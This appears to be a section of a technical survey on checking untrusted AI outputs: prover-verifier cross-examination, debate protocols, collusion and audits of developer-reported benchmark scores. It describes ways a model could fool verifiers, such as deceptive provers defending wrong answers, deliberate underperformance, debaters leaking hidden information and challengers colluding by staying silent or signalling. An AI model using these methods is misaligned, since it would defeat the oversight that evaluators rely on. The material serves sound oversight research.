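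Zhang and colleagues ran two tests of this on GPQA. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku 4.5 was again the verifier and was not told about the instruction. In the first test, Sonnet picked a plausible wrong option and argued for it. In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to maintain a convincing defence. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9.1%) in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance.

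The researchers caution that these rates cover two scripted strategies and do not limit what other strategies could achieve. The second result lets an evaluator be 95% confident that the script it tested would succeed less than about 13% of the time on similar questions. More runs would narrow that estimate but would not show how well a model trained against Haiku would do.

The tests also made Sonnet lie on every question, including easy ones. When Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 15% of its wrong answers, more than in either test. The numbers are small, but the likely reason is that Sonnet tends to make mistakes on hard questions, which Haiku also finds hard to judge. A deceptive model that could choose when to lie would choose questions like these. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the deception tests on HLE, where Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers Sonnet gave without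 being told to deceive.

A more capable model may also be more persuasive. In a setup called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, often started with the right answer. After hearing a single adviser, it switched from right to wrong about three times as often as from wrong to right (11.5% against 3.7%).

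A second adviser may not help the judge if the two advisers work separately. In preliminary experiments on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested adding an independent adviser that defended its own answer. The larger judge did no better than with one adviser, and the smaller judge did significantly worse. Neither adviser had seen the other's work, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. Having a second system cross-examine the first is a different method with its own assumptions.

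### Whether more rounds reduce the error

A longer cross-examination seems safer. Sedoc and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which a false claim that gets through each round with probability at most $q$ gets through $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$. With $q=0.5$ and 10 independent rounds, that bound is about 0.1%, as in the pen test.

They add that this guarantee does not carry over to ordinary language models. The formula requires $q$ to limit the chance that a claim survives each round, even when it has survived all the earlier ones. The examiner's fresh coin tosses ensured this in the pen test, but a verifier that misses a flaw because it lacks some knowledge will still lack that knowledge in the next round.

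Suppose that the verifier cannot see the flaw in 6% of false claims and has a 50% chance per round of catching the flaw in each of the others. The error after $T$ rounds is then

$$0.06+0.94\times 0.5^T.$$

The error is 53% after one round, 8.9% after five and 6.1% after ten, and it never falls below 6%, however many rounds are run. An evaluator who measured the 53% and assumed the rounds were independent would expect an error of $0.53^{10}$, or about 0.17%, after ten rounds. The real error would be about 35 times as high.

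One cause of such blind spots is missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) finds that an automated judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies where it can't see. For example, a verifier that reads only a report of an experiment can't detect that nobody ran the experiment. Asking more questions won't solve this unless the verifier can also check the laboratory's records.

The 6% is also an average over false claims that the model did not choose for being hard to detect. A model able to identify what the verifier cannot check could limit its false claims to those things, and the verifier would then accept almost all of them.

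Zhang and colleagues show how to bound the error when the task has a suitable structure. In the schedule example, the organiser lists every requirement before questioning starts, then draws one at random to check in each round. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a fault, whatever the model has replied before. The organiser can also ask about suspicious entries, as long as they fix the share of random draws in advance.

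The guarantee is real, but it can require so many checks that checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. If the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time, they need 332 passed checks to bring the error below 5%. If only one round in five is a random draw, they need 1,663.

A long review can also reject true claims, because each round adds another chance of an honest mistake. If 2% of rounds contained one, a true claim would pass 332 rounds only about once in 800 attempts.

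Some tasks allow a much shorter review. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices). The verifier can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which are much easier to calculate than the full product. If the product is wrong, the two sides match at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues work out an example in which the verifier should accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Four checks could accept more than 5% of false claims, five meet both targets, and six no longer guarantee accepting 90% of true claims. The example uses assumed reliability figures, because neither paper tested the procedure with human verifiers.

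### Correlated errors among verifiers

Several verifiers might catch false claims that one would miss. If three verifiers each missed 6% of false claims independently, all three would miss only about one in 4,600. But language models tend to make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

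The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Choosing verifiers from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

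*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This suggests that a second verifier would catch many errors the first one missed, but it does not show that their errors are independent. If overlap means the share of two verifiers' combined errors that both made, two independent verifiers that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

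Comparing verifiers in pairs can also miss the most important case, when all of them are wrong together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations do not determine how often this happens. For example, suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of false claims, and any two of them both accept 1%, as they would if they were independent. All three may still accept the same 1%, ten times the 0.1% that full independence would give. An evaluator who requires all verifiers to agree should therefore measure how often they all accept the same false claim.

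If the tested model and the verifier share a false belief, the model can defend it sincerely and the verifier will have no reason to question it. A copy of the tested model is an especially poor verifier because it shares the model's mistaken beliefs and may also share any tendency to deceive.

### Setting up a cross-examination

The evaluator should choose a verifier by testing it on true and false claims from the field in question, because overall scores can hide large differences between fields. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 77% of the accepted mathematics answers on HLE were right, compared with 28% of the others. In engineering, which had only 25 questions, 31% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 56% of the others. A verifier like this could be useful in mathematics, but the evaluator should not rely on it in engineering without better evidence.

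A stricter verifier is not always better, because it can reject everything. When Sedoc and colleagues told Haiku to challenge by default, the share of answers it accepted fell from 77% to 65%, and the accuracy of the accepted answers rose from 84.2% to 89.9%. But the answers it did not accept were also right more often, with accuracy rising from 52.2% to 60.9%. Giving the verifier tools, such as a calculator or access to the original records, may help more, because these can let it catch errors it would otherwise miss.

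The evaluator can choose the number of rounds by plotting how often the verifier accepts true and false claims after each round on practice questions. Once the rate for false claims levels off, further rounds only make it harder for true claims to pass. The evaluator should fix the number of rounds before the real test. If the rate for false claims levels off above the error they can tolerate, they need a different verifier or better evidence.

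The rule for abstaining also needs to be fixed in advance. A sensible rule is to accept an answer only if it is unchanged and has passed every required check, reject it if a check exposes a flaw, and abstain if the rounds run out or the verifier can't judge a reply. An abstention does not show that the answer is wrong or that the model is unable to answer.

Retries weaken the rule. One version of prover-verifier deliberation gives the prover up to six attempts, with a summary of the earlier failures. With six independent attempts and a 9.1% chance of success on each, a deceptive prover would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should allow one attempt per claim or measure the false acceptance rate over the whole series.

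That measurement requires provers that try to deceive. The evaluator gives a strong model questions with known answers and asks it to defend wrong answers while the real verifier questions it. The prover should know how the verifier works and be allowed to practise against it and choose the questions where a lie is most likely to succeed. If possible, the evaluator should also train a prover to fool the verifier. The evaluator should then report the highest rate at which any strategy fooled the verifier, because an average would hide the one that works.

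## Having a second system cross-examine the first

A judge who misses a flaw in a long argument will often recognise it once someone points it out. In a debate, a second AI system tries to point out such flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One system, the defender, argues that an answer is right. Another, the challenger, argues that it is wrong, and a weaker judge decides who wins. In an evaluation, the tested model is usually the defender.

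### What replaces the model's honesty

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define the guarantee that a debate should give:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the defender follows the protocol, the judge accepts with probability at least $c$, whatever the challenger does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and the challenger follows the protocol, the judge accepts with probability at most $s$, whatever the defender does.

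Here $c$ is above one half and $s$ is below it.

Soundness in an interactive proof requires only a trustworthy verifier, while in a debate it also requires a challenger that can find the error and will report it. The evaluator doesn't have to know which side is honest, but the guarantee fails if neither side is.

Developers can give the challenger a motive to find the other system's errors by training both on a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If exposing real errors is the best way to win, a challenger trying only to win will look for them. This kind of competition also works for some tasks that depend on human judgement and for which a single system can't efficiently prove its answer.

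The challenger's ability matters as much as its motive. Suppose it finds the flaw in 80% of false answers, and the judge recognises 90% of the flaws it points out. If the judge accepts everything else, 28% of false answers get through.

### Pinning down an ambiguous claim

To save the judge's time, the debaters can split a long argument into parts and debate only the part they disagree about. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. However, a dishonest defender can change what a word means as the debate moves from one part to another.

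Suppose a contract lets a buyer reject goods within 20 working days of delivery, which is 28 calendar days, and makes payment due 25 calendar days after delivery. The defender falsely claims that the buyer never has to pay before the time to reject the goods runs out. It argues that the buyer has 20 days to reject the goods, that payment is due after 25 days, and that 20 is less than 25. Whichever number the challenger disputes, the defender wins by quoting the contract and correctly explaining that it meant working days for the 20 and calendar days for the 25.

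A judge could spot the trick in an argument this short. In a longer one, the judge may not have time to read every definition, and the challenger's explanation of how a meaning shifted can sound as evasive as the defender's.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020 to stop a defender in a debate from reinterpreting its earlier statements when challenged. The challenger can question a copy of the defender whose input ends at the disputed statement. That input doesn't show which part the challenger will attack or what the defender has argued since. With a language model, the evaluator can create such a copy by removing the later messages from the model's input.

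In the contract example, the challenger asks the copy what kind of days it means in each part. If the copy says calendar days throughout, the challenger disputes the first part and shows the judge the clause about working days. If the copy says working days throughout, the challenger disputes the second part. If the copy says working days in the first part and calendar days in the second, the challenger disputes the comparison, because 28 is more than 25. Every consistent answer makes one part of the argument false. If the defender then contradicts its copy, the challenger shows the judge both answers.

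The defender could try to avoid committing itself by giving an ambiguous answer. The challenger can then ask several copies of the defender the same question, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers. If each copy chooses between two meanings at random, five copies will all agree one time in 16. An honest defender's copies may also disagree about a detail it never considered, so the judge should count a contradiction only when it affects the disputed claim.

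Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, an efficient judge can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Challenging one step of a long computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study debate in which the honest debater has only realistic computing power. Their protocols are doubly efficient, like the interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, so an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires.

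The simplest version applies to computations in which each step has one correct answer. The defender writes out every step, and the challenger disputes one of them. The judge checks only that step and the earlier results it uses, however long the computation is. If the defender's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by running the computation itself.

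Human judgement is less predictable, because two people may answer the same question differently. The main protocol therefore deals with a randomised computation, in which some steps ask a randomly chosen person a yes-or-no question. The defender claims that the computation ends in "yes" with probability at least two thirds. Each step then works as follows:

1. The defender states the probability that the answer to this step is "yes", given the steps so far.
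2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most the stated probability, they record "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. The challenger can stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many people. The defender wins if the share who answer "yes" is close enough to its figure, and loses if it isn't.
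5. If the challenger disputes nothing, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

Suppose the defender gives a probability of 0.75 and the copies return 0.62 and 0.71. These add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the debaters record "yes". The result is random as long as one copy honestly picks a random number, whatever number the other returns.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the judge has to ask people about that study but can ignore the rest of the review.

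Small errors in the stated probabilities could still add up over a long computation. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be $K$-Lipschitz. Let $O$ stand for people's real answers and $O'$ for slightly different ones. For any other answers $O'$, the probability of a final "yes" must satisfy

$$|P_O(\text{yes})-P_{O'}(\text{yes})| < K\,\max_z |P(O(z)=\text{yes})-P(O'(z)=\text{yes})|,$$

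where the maximum is over all questions $z$. If $K=2$ and no single probability changes by more than one percentage point, the final probability changes by less than two points.

A survey average is stable in this sense because small errors in individual answers barely change it. Calculating whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is unstable, since one changed answer reverses the result. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer, the odd-or-even result will be wrong almost half the time.

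The judge's work grows with $K^2$ but not with the number of steps, which is useful for very long computations. But even with $K=1$, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the one disputed question under the constants in the published protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the work grows, and the version they verified in Lean uses different constants. But the published protocol rejects a figure when the sample differs from it by about a sixth of a percentage point, and measuring a share that precisely takes hundreds of thousands of answers, whatever the other constants are. Anyone using this method in practice would have to accept a much less precise check.

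One debate is also weak evidence. The theorem guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates would reduce either error to about 2%.

### What a winning debater can hide

Even when a debate ends in the correct verdict, the defender may have used it to influence the judge on another question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The defender correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge comes away with a view about the cause, which they did not have to decide.

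Holland and colleagues study this mathematically using the protocol for randomised computations. The defender estimates each probability honestly and then shifts it by a small amount $\Delta$, upwards if a hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. They prove that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is about $150K$, the defender's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's real chance of ending in "yes". Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$ over $T$ steps, until little uncertainty remains.

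The leak is slow. With $K=1$, the largest shift this result covers is one part in 2,400, and $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The result also assumes that the answer at each step is uncertain, because an almost certain answer leaves no room for a shift. An evaluator who only needs the verdict can largely ignore the leak. It matters more if people reuse the transcripts for other decisions, or if another AI system reads them.

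Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object to the average error over a window of $W$ steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but a constant shift does not, so the judge can detect shifts as small as $1/(d\sqrt W)$. With a window of 256 steps that is $1/(16d)$, and halving it takes 1,024 steps. A defender that makes such a shift wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest defender of a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. But the judge has more to check, and the proof covers only this way of leaking information. A defender that shifted its figures up and down in a prearranged pattern could keep the average error near zero.

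### Errors that neither side can find

These protocols work because an honest challenger can find a wrong step by repeating the computation. But an argument can contain an error that nobody in the debate knows how to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the standard example, someone multiplies two secret primes to make a 600-digit number. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. The defender claims that the number is prime anyway, arguing that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which, so the challenger has to guess. The debaters then split the chosen half and repeat the process until one candidate remains, which takes about 1,000 guesses. If the challenger guesses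 wrong even once, the defender is left with a true claim to defend.

The challenger could instead present the proof that the fast test works. The defender can reply that this proof also contains an error that the defender can't locate. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides. In this case the challenger might persuade the judge by explaining that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Barnes and Christiano also ran into the problem when people debated physics puzzles, where such an explanation is harder to give.

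Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much, because it will usually miss a single wrong step, and the false argument then looks as good as a true one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has the challenger estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true. The defender can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that part. The challenger no longer has to find the error, as long as the defender cannot show its estimates to be wrong.

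If the defender splits the range of possible factors into 1,000 equal parts, the challenger can give each part a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates imply one expected factor across the range, so they do not support the claim that the number is prime. A defender that doesn't know where the factor is can't improve on these estimates. The proof makes this precise with computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient method can reliably tell two sets of answers apart. A defender with limited computing power therefore can't reliably tell good estimates from the truth.

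However, an honest defender can lose under this protocol. Suppose a true argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. A challenger could rate each step at 99.9%, which is nearly right and so hard to dispute. But if the errors were independent, the chance that all the steps hold would be about 37%.

The guarantee therefore requires stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. An evaluator could ask the tested model for several separate lines of argument, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on every step of one long chain. A model that has the right answer but only a fragile argument for it may still lose.

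### Experiments with judges

In early experiments from 2022, debates about reading-comprehension questions often failed to make judges more accurate than simple baselines, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Later experiments had better results. In one common design, the debaters could read a long article, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which human and AI judges reached more accurate verdicts through debate than through consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. When both adviser and judge were people, many of the judge's mistakes happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

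A comparison with consultancy can flatter debate, because a dishonest adviser may leave the judge worse off than no adviser at all. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, instead compares judges' answers before and after a debate. People improved, but the results for AI judges were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | p-value |
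|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and the decline for Sonnet 4 is not significant. Since there were no comparable gains in most of the settings tested, one barely significant result is weak evidence that debate helps AI judges. An evaluator who plans to use an AI judge should measure whether debate helps that judge on the kind of question it will judge.

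*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a weaker judge can grade a stronger model's answers better after hearing a critic. In the debate condition, the critic responds to the proposed answer, so it can address that answer's mistakes.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* replaces the contest with a joint effort by the two systems to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can check. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%. The method could suit judges who are easily swayed by rhetoric. But an evaluator who suspects the tested model of deception would first need to know whether the model can steer the discussion away from the flaw in its answer.

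### Measuring ability with critics

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of debate to compare models on questions without an answer key. Its method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct if no critic can show a specific error in it.

They tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Phi-4, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer, which made 352 questions. The other seven models then tried to answer each question, for a total of 2,464 attempts. Each question went through the following process:

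1. The other models look for errors in the author's own answer and for ambiguities in the question. If they establish either, the question is dropped along with every attempt at it.
2. The author reads each remaining answer and either accepts it or claims a specific error. It can also object that an answer is too obscure to check.
3. If the author objects, the two models debate the objection for up to five turns each.
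4. The models not involved in the dispute vote on the objection. If they are not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

The first step prevents models from winning by writing impossible questions. It left 1,897 attempts, of which the answering model won 1,226 (64.6%). With up to five tries per area, the four strongest models wrote an acceptable question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight.

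Marro and colleagues turn these results into scores with a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings. If $\beta$ is the answering model's strength and $\theta$ is the difficulty of the question, the model's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\theta)}}.$$

A model whose strength equals a question's difficulty wins half of the time, and a model two points stronger wins 88% of the time. The researchers estimate strength and difficulty from the results, so nobody has to judge how hard a question is. When they fitted the formula to some of the questions, it correctly predicted 92.2% of the outcomes on the others. Always predicting that the answering model would win was correct 64.6% of the time.

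The scores also agreed with results from three recent mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. However, four of the models scored above 80% in all three competitions, and the other four scored below 28%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but hardly tests whether it can rank models of similar ability.

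Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings barely changed. They take this as a sign that people could still settle disputes between systems more capable than themselves. But most of the disputes were easy. The panel reached a unanimous verdict on 576 objections to answers and upheld 566 of them, so an adjudicator that upheld every objection would have been wrong about only ten. A dishonest critic would be a harder test, because it would choose objections that sound right.

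An answer that survives cross-examination may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was between 14% and 19% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. But this comparison misses cases where two models gave the same wrong answer, which strong models may do more often because their errors tend to be similar.

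A high score supports the lower-bound claim that the model can produce answers these critics could not fault. The claim is only as strong as the critics, and an evaluator can repeat the test on the same questions when better critics appear. As in other evaluations, a low score is weak evidence of inability, because a model can lose on purpose by giving bad answers.

### Weaker opponents and fallible judges

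A very capable model's only equal opponent may be a copy of itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which a weaker system checked a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but it succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

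The theorem about doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the honest challenger can run the whole computation and accurately predict how people would answer each question. A challenger that doesn't understand a step can't tell whether it is wrong. A copy of the tested model is as capable as the original but shares its mistaken beliefs. A model from another developer may notice different errors, but it may also be weaker. An evaluator who has the resources should use both kinds of challenger.

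The theorem also treats human judgement as correct by definition, so if most people would wrongly approve a step, the protocol counts that step as right. Debate can make this worse, because each side can search for the points on which the judge is easiest to mislead. Suppose a judge evaluates 99.9% of steps correctly. A true argument with 10,000 steps will still contain about ten that the judge would wrongly reject. A dishonest challenger needs to find only one of them, so the judge's average accuracy is a poor predictor of the outcome.

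A better test of the judge uses debaters who are trying to mislead it. The evaluator can have a strong model attack answers known to be right and defend answers known to be wrong, against a competent opponent each time, and measure how often the judge rejects the right answers and accepts the wrong ones.

### Collusion

The worst case is a challenger that finds an error and stays silent. Zero-sum rewards penalize silence during training, but they do not guarantee that the trained system will still try to win. Two copies of a model may both prefer a verdict that leads to the model's release. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that after training, developers should run the debates without human judges and trust the defender's answer unless the challenger objects. If the two systems colluded, the challenger could stay silent and any answer would be accepted.

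Collusion could also defeat the joint coin toss. If both copies choose their numbers according to a shared plan, they can decide the result of each step while still stating every probability correctly. The version verified in Lean prevents this by taking its random numbers from outside the debate.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has a similar weak point. When the model that wrote a question accepts another model's answer, the answering model wins immediately and no other critic reviews the answer. This settled 1,201 of the 1,897 attempts. A model could therefore help another by accepting its wrong answers. Letting every other model criticise each answer would make this harder, because only one critic would need to report the error.

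Colluding systems may not have to lie. Holland and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models manipulated beliefs by choosing which evidence to present, without making directly false claims. A defender could perhaps also signal to the challenger through small shifts in its figures, like those in Holland and colleagues' own proof. Preventing the two systems from communicating outside the debate would not stop signals sent within it.

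The evaluator can test for collusion without knowing how it works. They secretly mix questions with known answers into the real ones, let the tested model answer all of them, and check whether the debate exposes the model's wrong answers to the questions with known answers. If the model gives 300 such wrong answers and the debate exposes them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the debate misses fewer than 1% of wrong answers of this kind, whether through collusion, a weak challenger or a gullible judge. This works only if the systems cannot tell which questions the evaluator can check, which is hard to arrange when nobody has been able to answer the real questions.

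## Checking test results that the developer produced

A developer can usually run many more evaluations than an outside auditor, especially when people have to grade the answers. The auditor could save work by using the developer's results, but the developer may want a particular score. Here the developer is the untrusted prover, and the auditor is a verifier who can repeat only a small part of the work.

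### Spot checks

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 questions and reports 90% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. To report 9,000 right answers instead of 8,000, the developer has to mark at least 1,000 wrong answers as right, which is one record in ten. An auditor who picks 44 records at random, puts those questions to the model and grades the answers will miss all the false marks with probability about

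$$0.9^{44}\approx 1\%.$$

An auditor working alone would need about 270 evaluations to tell 90% accuracy from 80% with a 1% chance of error either way. The developer's records help even more when the gap between claimed and true accuracy is small. If the developer claims 90% and the true accuracy is 89%, at least one record in a hundred is false. Checking 459 records is then enough, whereas an auditor working alone would need about 20,000 evaluations.

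The auditor must keep secret which records it will check until the developer has handed over all the marks, or a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them. Otherwise the developer could make sure that those records are correct. The auditor also has to be able to reproduce the model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so both sides should run the model with the same random numbers.

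These checks show whether the answers to the 10,000 questions were marked correctly, but not whether the questions are typical. A test set can be unusually easy, by luck or by design.

### How much work each side has to do

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out what an audit requires when it also allows for sampling error. The audit should accept a claimed score if the true average is within $\varepsilon_c$ of it and reject the claim if the true average is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. Between these limits, either verdict is allowed. The difference $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$ is the tolerance gap. Computer scientists call such a protocol an interactive proof of proximity, because it establishes only that the claim is close to the truth.

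Suppose the developer claims 90% accuracy, and the audit should accept if this is within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject if it is off by more than 5. The gap is then 0.04. A simple version of the audit has four steps:

1. The auditor draws $m=8\ln(2/\delta)/g^2$ questions at random and sends them to the developer. With $\delta=0.01$, that is 26,492 questions.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a mark for each answer.
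3. The auditor rejects if the average mark differs from the claim by more than $\varepsilon_c+g/2$, which is 3 points here.
4. The auditor re-tests 459 randomly chosen records and rejects if any mark is false.

With 99% probability, the model's accuracy on the sample is within 1 point of its true accuracy. In that case, a claim that is off by more than 5 points differs from the sample accuracy by more than 4 points. Marks that pass step 3 have an average within 3 points of the claim, so more than 1% of them must be false. The spot checks miss all the false marks with probability below 1%, so the probability of accepting such a claim is at most 2%.

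For a gap of $g$, the developer makes on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the auditor $1/g$, so halving the gap quadruples the developer's work but only doubles the auditor's. An auditor working alone would need about 5,800 evaluations for the same gap and error limit, about twelve times as many as with the developer's help. The developer has to do more evaluations than the auditor would have done alone. Couteau and colleagues think this is reasonable, since the developer is the one who benefits from a favourable certificate.

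The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better. The auditor needs at least on the order of $1/g$ evaluations, because if a developer falsifies one record in a hundred, an auditor who checks only ten has about a 90% chance of missing it. Together, the two sides need at least on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations. The paper's more elaborate protocol reduces communication by having the developer send a total instead of every mark. In this example the marks fit into about three kilobytes, so spot checks are good enough.

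An older line of work, called PAC verification, lets a weak verifier check the results of an untrusted learner. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits it to Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff. The verifier checks whether the learner's model is nearly as good as the best one in some class. If the best spam filter of a certain type gets 30% of messages wrong, one that gets 31% wrong could pass. Couteau and colleagues instead certify the error rate itself, whether it is high or low.

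### Real questions and generated ones

If the claim is about real users, the auditor has to collect all 26,492 questions, even though they re-test only 459 of the answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot avoid this by questioning the developer more, except when the claimed rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the model can answer 90% of one population's questions and 84% of another's. A dishonest developer serving the second population can give the auditor exactly the replies that an honest developer serving the first would give. The auditor can detect the difference only by collecting a large sample of questions themselves.

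The auditor faces a serious obstacle when the developer holds the only records of what users ask, because the developer could hand over only the easy questions. The auditor would need another source, such as volunteers who share their conversations.

An auditor needs fewer samples to check a claimed rate that is close to zero. If a developer claims that its model never gives harmful answers, and the audit should reject that claim when the true rate is above 1%, the auditor needs only 461 samples for a 1% chance of error. The auditor can grade all of these without the developer's help.

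Using generated questions also reduces the auditor's work. A generator is a program that turns a string of random bits into a question, so the auditor can send the developer a short seed for producing the whole test set. The auditor then has to generate only the questions they re-test.

But the certificate covers only questions from the generator. Suppose the share of any set of questions differs by at most 3 percentage points between real and generated questions. A certificate that the model's accuracy is within 5 points of the claim then guarantees only that it is within 8 points for real users. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the generated questions, even a 1-point mismatch could change the model's accuracy for that group by up to 22 points. The protocols don't measure the mismatch, and measuring it may take a large sample of real questions.

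### One test set for many auditors

With generated questions, many auditors can share one test set if nobody can influence which questions it contains. The procedure is as follows:

1. The parties fix the model, the generator, the grading rules and the method for turning a public random number into seeds.
2. They name a future event that will supply the number, such as a particular lottery draw.
3. After the draw, the developer runs the model on all the questions and keeps the answers.
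4. Each auditor secretly chooses some records and re-tests them.

The parties name in advance the lottery draw that will select the test questions, so the developer can't pick easy questions or wait for a favourable draw. A lottery is a good source of randomness because anyone able to rig it would have a more profitable use for that ability than influencing the test.

The same answers can support several claims. Certifying 20 averages at once takes about 41,500 questions, compared with 26,492 for one, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. If a claim needs a new kind of human judgement, people still have to grade the answers again.

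The public number selects the questions, but each auditor must choose privately which records to check. If the auditors all used the same lottery draw to choose, the developer would know which marks it could safely falsify.

Having many auditors also creates a risk. If 100 auditors each have a 1% chance of missing a false claim, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will accept it, and the developer could publish only that verdict. If each auditor makes 917 checks instead of 459, each one's chance of missing the false marks falls to about 0.01%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 misses them falls below 1%.

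### When the two sides grade differently

So far, one false mark has been enough to reject a claim. That is too strict when people grade the answers, because two honest graders may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. If they disagree on 1% of answers, an honest developer has about a 1% chance of passing 459 checks without a mismatch.

Couteau and colleagues therefore let the scores differ by any amount on a fraction $\rho$ of the questions and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest, with all scores between 0 and 1. The average disagreement is then at most

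$$\kappa=\rho+(1-\rho)\gamma.$$

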